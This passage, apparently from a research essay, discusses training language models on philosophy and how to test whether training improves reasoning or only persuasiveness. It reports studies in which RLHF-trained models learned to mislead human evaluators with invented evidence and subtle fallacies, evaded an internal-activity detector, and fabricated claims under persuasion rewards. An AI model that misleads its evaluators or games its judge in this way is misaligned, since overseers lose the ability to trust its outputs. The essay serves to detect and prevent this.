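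In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, deceptive answers scored worse than honest ones when only one participant was deceptive, but better when two or three were. A much smaller predictor was better at rewarding honesty, though its results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive.

Using different models would reduce both problems. The method still worked when the participants came from three different model families, so it doesn't depend entirely on copies resembling one another. A second theorem in the paper shows that honesty is approximately an equilibrium even among participants with different starting beliefs, given enough participants and predictors drawn from the same varied population. But models from different companies learn from much of the same writing, so they probably share many philosophical mistakes.

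### Credences that depend on the wording

All these methods assume that a model has one credence to report. Suppose it gives 0.8 when asked whether it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley to save five people, and 0.2 when asked whether it is permissible to divert the trolley and kill someone, although both questions are about the same act. If there were an answer key, training would push both numbers toward the right answer. Training on a panel's judgments would not do this if the change of wording affects the panel's members in the same way, and would instead reward the model for learning how each wording influences people.

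This problem can be partly solved without knowing the correct answers. Moving inconsistent credences to the nearest consistent ones always reduces the total Brier penalty, and here the nearest consistent credences are 0.5 for both questions. A developer could therefore ask each question in many ways and train the model to give the average of its answers every time. This makes the answers stable, but if most of the wordings are slanted in the same direction, the average will be too.

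### If there is nothing to be right about

A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the claims to which they give a credence of 0.7 are true. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes sense for moral claims. In the survey by Bourget and Chalmers, 62% of philosophers accepted or leaned toward moral realism, roughly the view that there are objective moral facts, and 26% toward anti-realism. On a separate question, 69% leaned toward the view that moral judgements express beliefs that can be true or false, and 21% toward the view that they express something else, such as an attitude.

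If moral realism is true, a model's moral credences are well or badly calibrated even though nobody can measure which. Training the model to be calibrated on other subjects is then a reasonable bet, and a panel's verdict is useful to the extent that experts are right about the moral facts. If moral truth is instead what people would accept after ideal reflection, predicting the verdict of a panel that deliberates for long enough is close to predicting the moral truth itself.

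If moral claims are neither true nor false, a credence of 0.7 that eating meat is wrong can't be calibrated, because there is no truth value for it to match. The number might still be useful as a measure of how much weight to give the view in a decision. For example, somebody might avoid meat when it is easy but eat it when a host has cooked it. People could judge whether they endorse the decisions such weights lead to, but no proper scoring rule applies to the weights.

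A single probability also doesn't show which of these situations a model's answer reflects. Developers could instead ask for the probabilities that a claim is true, that it is false, and that there is no fact of the matter. Someone who finds the arguments about eating meat evenly balanced might answer 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, while someone who doubts that there are moral facts might answer 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. Asked for one number, both might say 50%. A better argument about animals could change the first person's answer considerably, but changing the second person's answer that much would take an argument about the nature of morality.

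## Testing whether the trained model reasons better or only writes better

Nearly all the rewards described so far depend at some point on what seems right to an expert, a panel or a judge model, so a model trained on them may learn to produce arguments that only seem right. Wei Dai has proposed training a model without directly rewarding plausibility, and using plausibility only to test for errors. The proposal also requires an independent reason to think the resulting model is good at philosophy.

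He points out that people who start out confused can come to find incompatible philosophies highly plausible, depending on the route they take, and gives the analytic, continental and non-Western traditions as examples. A model that had learned only to be plausible might lead readers to any of several conclusions, and they would probably be satisfied with whichever they reached.

One reply is that everybody optimizes for plausibility, including a philosopher working alone, who keeps the ideas that seem good and drops the rest. But the philosopher both invents and checks the ideas, whereas a trained model has a separate judge, and the model may be much better at finding convincing arguments than the judge is at seeing through them. This gap leads to over-optimization, and it is why a judge can be good enough to check the model's work but not to train it.

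Every available reward for philosophy depends partly on plausibility, so developers can't follow the principle strictly, but they can follow it partly by holding back at least one measure from every training step. Choosing between training runs counts as a training step. Suppose 20 runs are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will be about 3.7 points too high on average. A developer who uses the held-back measure to pick a run, then reports that run's score, will report an improvement that doesn't exist. To avoid this, the developer needs a second held-back measure that is used only once, at the end.

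### When approval rises and correctness doesn't

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, showed why a held-back measure matters. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train two 7-billion-parameter models, small by current standards. One chose between two answers to questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs.

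The rewards imitated human approval. A program received a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests available, because students in a pilot study had checked programs with only 2.4 simple tests on average. People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had 3 minutes for each answer and 10 for each program.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate (%) | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved (%) |
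|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9 before, 58.5 after | 41.0 before, 65.1 after |
| Questions, general chat preferences | 9.4 | 40.8 before, 48.2 after | 46.7 before, 70.2 after |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3 before, 45.7 after | 18.3 points higher after |

The models' correctness barely changed. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The question-answering model had learned to pick or invent evidence for wrong answers, and to give consistent arguments with subtle causal fallacies. The programs had become harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

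The evaluators had limited time, which limits what this shows about philosophers, since an LMCA rater spends longer on a much shorter text. But the reward in the first row came from people who had judged similar answers with no time limit, so careful judging at that stage didn't prevent the problem. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. It had been nearly perfect at identifying a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did no better than chance on these models.

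A later study, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), found that the same kind of training led evaluators to give more than 80% of answers the top rating. On one of its benchmarks, training also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models only for changing a listener's beliefs. After 100 training steps with stubborn listeners, invented claims rose from about 1 per game to more than 6. Nearly 100% of games contained false information after training with stubborn listeners, compared with 73% after training with neutral ones. Making a gullible judge harder to convince may therefore lead models to invent more claims.

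Researchers could run a similar experiment on a subject close to philosophy by using DTBench's capability questions, which have right answers. A small model would answer the questions and argue for its answers, both before and after training. People who aren't decision theorists would then say which answers they accept. If they accepted more of the wrong answers after training, the model would have become more misleading, however good its essays looked.

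### Planted flaws

Another way to get a known answer is to insert a flaw into a good argument. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) presents five datasets of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Some solutions are correct, and others contain flaws that experts marked. For some of the datasets, models introduced the flaws, and experts reviewed the results and sometimes rewrote them.

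None of the five covers philosophy, but the method would apply there too. In the LMCA critique of approval voting, Alice slightly prefers A to B, and should vote only for A if she is confident that C will lose. Changing "is confident that C will lose" to "fears that C will win" breaks the argument, because she should then also vote for B to help defeat C.

Recchia and colleagues stress that a judge can reject a flawed solution without having found the flaw. Most earlier research on overseeing AI checked only whether judges reached the right verdict. Here is an invented example with 50 flawed arguments and 50 sound ones:

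| What the model did | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Objected to a flawed argument | 30 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Named the planted flaw | 24 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Objected to a sound argument | 10 of 50 | 20 of 50 |

Correct verdicts rise from 70% to 75%, but the model finds only one more flaw. It has mostly learned to object more often, and perhaps to notice that altered sentences sound slightly odd. If the test had contained only flawed arguments, the training would have looked like a great success.

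Experts should confirm the planted flaws and also read the model's objections to the supposedly sound arguments, since some of those objections may be correct. The test would give no credit to a model that correctly detects that something is wrong but can't say what. That seems acceptable if the aim is to produce arguments that people can check. A bigger limitation is that planted flaws tend to be local. It is hard to plant a mistake that affects a whole essay, such as addressing the wrong question.

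### The same argument in plain and polished prose

The weak reply to the Aunt Dahlia argument is that the first premise already contains an "ought". A more polished writer might make the same mistake this way: "For all its ingenuity, the derivation quietly presupposes in its opening premise the very normativity it purports to generate."

To measure how much style affects a model's ratings, researchers could write a strong and a weak reply, each in plain and polished prose, and have the model rate all four. Suppose it gives the strong reply 0.70 in plain prose and 0.80 in polished prose, and the weak one 0.40 and 0.60. Replacing the weak argument with the strong one adds 0.25 on average, while polishing adds 0.15. Successful training should increase the first number and bring the second close to zero. An ordinary paraphrase test would miss the effect of polish unless the paraphrases were also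 more polished than the originals.

The same idea works for arguments the model writes. A separate model would rewrite critiques from before and after training in the same plain style, and experts would compare the earlier critiques with the later ones in both the original and the rewritten wording. If they preferred the later critiques 65% of the time in the original wording but 50% of the time after rewriting, the training would have improved the prose and not the reasoning. Better prose is still useful, since an unclear argument is hard to assess, but a developer should know which of the two the training improved.

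The rewriting model could also repair a bad argument or blur a distinction that a good argument depends on, so an expert should compare a sample of the rewrites with the originals.

### Criteria that the training left out

A model trained with a rubric may learn the rubric's items and nothing else. To check for this, a developer could write ten criteria for a good critique, choose seven at random for training, and keep the other three for testing. Random choice matters because the developer might otherwise test on criteria that the model already meets.

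One useful criterion is whether the critique describes the position in terms its defenders would accept. Another is whether the same reasoning would refute something obviously true. For example, the argument that we should reject utilitarianism because philosophers disagree about it would also rule out every rival theory.

If the model's average score rises from 0.5 to 0.8 on the seven training criteria but stays at 0.5 on the three held back, it has learned only to meet the training criteria. A rise to 0.6 or 0.7 on the held-back criteria would suggest a more general improvement. Experts, or at least a different judge model, should score the answers on the held-back criteria, because phrases that earn undeserved scores from the training judge on one criterion may do the same on others.

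### Blind comparison by philosophers

The most direct test is to show philosophers two critiques of the same position, one written by the model before training and one after, and ask which is the better argument. They shouldn't know which is which, and the order should be random.

If training made no difference, they would choose the trained model's critique about half the time. Let $p$ be the share of pairs in which they really prefer it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the preference, with a 5% risk of seeing one where none exists, a researcher needs about

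$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

pairs. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For a preference of 60%, the top of the fraction is about 1.39 and the bottom is 0.1, which gives 194 pairs.

At ten minutes per critique, each pair takes 20 minutes:

| True preference for the trained model | Pairs needed | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|
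| 55% | about 780 | about 260 |
| 60% | 194 | about 65 |
| 70% | 47 | about 16 |

Cooper and colleagues report that rating a critique takes 5 to 15 minutes, so rating both critiques in all 194 pairs would take about 32 to 97 hours. Choosing the better critique in each pair might be quicker than rating both in full, because the expert reads the position only once. But pairs on which the expert has no preference don't add to the count, so the researcher would need some extra pairs.

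The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, so each should be about a different position. Asking a second expert to judge the same 194 pairs would show how much experts agree, but it wouldn't be equivalent to 388 pairs. LMCA has 560 positions, which is enough, but if the developer has already used them to train the judge, it would need new ones.

Even a clear preference wouldn't prove that the trained model reasons better, because the philosophers also judge by what seems right to them. If they preferred its critiques but it hadn't improved at finding planted flaws, the pattern that Wen and colleagues found would be a serious possibility.

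### Having a judge rate the model's own critiques

Spending sixty-five hours on testing is practical for a finished model but not for every version produced during training. Cooper and colleagues describe a quicker test. The model under test writes a new critique of an LMCA position, and a judge model rates that critique after seeing the rubric and the rated critiques of the same position. A developer can run the test on the same positions before and after training and compare the average ratings.

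Here the judge's scores have to match the experts' ratings in absolute terms, and a low ranking error doesn't guarantee that. Many positions have only bad critiques, so for those the judge would have examples of critiques rated 0.1 but none rated 0.9.

If the judge overrates both versions of the model equally, its errors partly cancel out in the comparison. They won't cancel if training has taught the model a style that the judge overrates. The judge should therefore not be the one that supplied the rewards, and preferably not a copy of the same underlying model. Having experts rate 50 of the new critiques from each version would take about 17 hours and show whether the judge had started to favour the trained version.

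### Checking after training for something else

Developers should also run such tests when they train a model for a purpose unrelated to philosophy, in case its judgement gets worse as a side effect. Dhoot and colleagues did this after training models to be cautious with money and other resources. They wrote twelve versions of a cautious character and trained copies of each model to answer as the model did when it had the description in its prompt. They then had two Gemma models, from Google, rate 747 human-written critiques from LMCA. The figures are average losses on the measure that compares the ratings themselves, so lower is better:

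| Version | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model (95% interval) | 0.355 (0.339–0.372) | 0.318 (0.301–0.335) |
| Twelve cautious characters (range) | 0.341–0.357 | 0.310–0.324 |
| Risk-seeking character | 0.352 | 0.314 |
| Risk-neutral character | 0.346 | 0.319 |
| Character unrelated to risk | 0.378 | 0.347 |

All the cautious versions stayed within the original model's interval. The only version outside it was the last, a friendly and meticulous character who looks after a small-town mineral collection. It became a worse judge in both models, although nothing in its description concerns arguments or risk. Dhoot and colleagues connect this with a sign that training had left these copies further from the behaviour they were supposed to imitate. The result is a good reason to test even when a side effect seems unlikely.

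The cautious characters' results don't rule out a small change. Of the 24 cautious copies, 20 did slightly better than the original. But the copies had very similar training and rated the same critiques, so this is much weaker evidence than 20 successes in 24 separate experiments. Comparing each copy with the original critique by critique would probably give narrower intervals. The test covered only judging, so it can't show whether the models' own arguments changed.

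The original token limit cut off most of Qwen3.8-27B's long answers mid-reasoning. The researchers raised the limit and reran the Qwen models on only 324 critiques. They left those scores out of the main comparison because the two sets weren't comparable.

Ignoring incomplete answers could have produced a false improvement, because the average leaves out any answer without a complete set of ratings. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.20 on 60 easy critiques and 0.45 on 40 hard ones, for an average of 0.30. Training then makes its reasoning longer, so that it runs out of tokens on all the hard critiques. Its average loss falls to 0.20, although none of its judgements have improved. A developer should report how many answers were incomplete and compare the model before and after training only on critiques it finished both times.

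### What to do next

No single test can separate better reasoning from better writing, but the combination of results often points to a particular fault in the training:

| Result after training | Likely explanation | Next training step |
|---|---|---|
| Experts prefer the new critiques even in plain prose, and the model names more planted flaws | The model reasons better | Continue, with new held-back tests |
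| Experts' preference disappears in plain prose | The model writes better | Have the judge score plain rewrites, and train it on weak arguments in polished prose |
| The model objects to more flawed arguments and more sound ones | It has learned to object | Add sound arguments, and reward the model for accepting them |
| Scores rise on the training criteria only | It has learned the rubric | Rewrite the criteria so that they describe what an argument must achieve |
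| The judge's ratings rise but the experts' don't | It is exploiting the judge | Return to an earlier version, and retrain the judge on expert ratings of recent critiques |
| Evaluators accept more wrong answers on questions with known answers | It has become more misleading | Discard this version and change the reward |
| The model judges critiques better but writes no better ones | The skill hasn't carried over to writing | Train on writing critiques as well |
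| Nothing changes measurably | The effect is small, or the test is too weak | Check for cut-off answers and add more pairs before changing the method |
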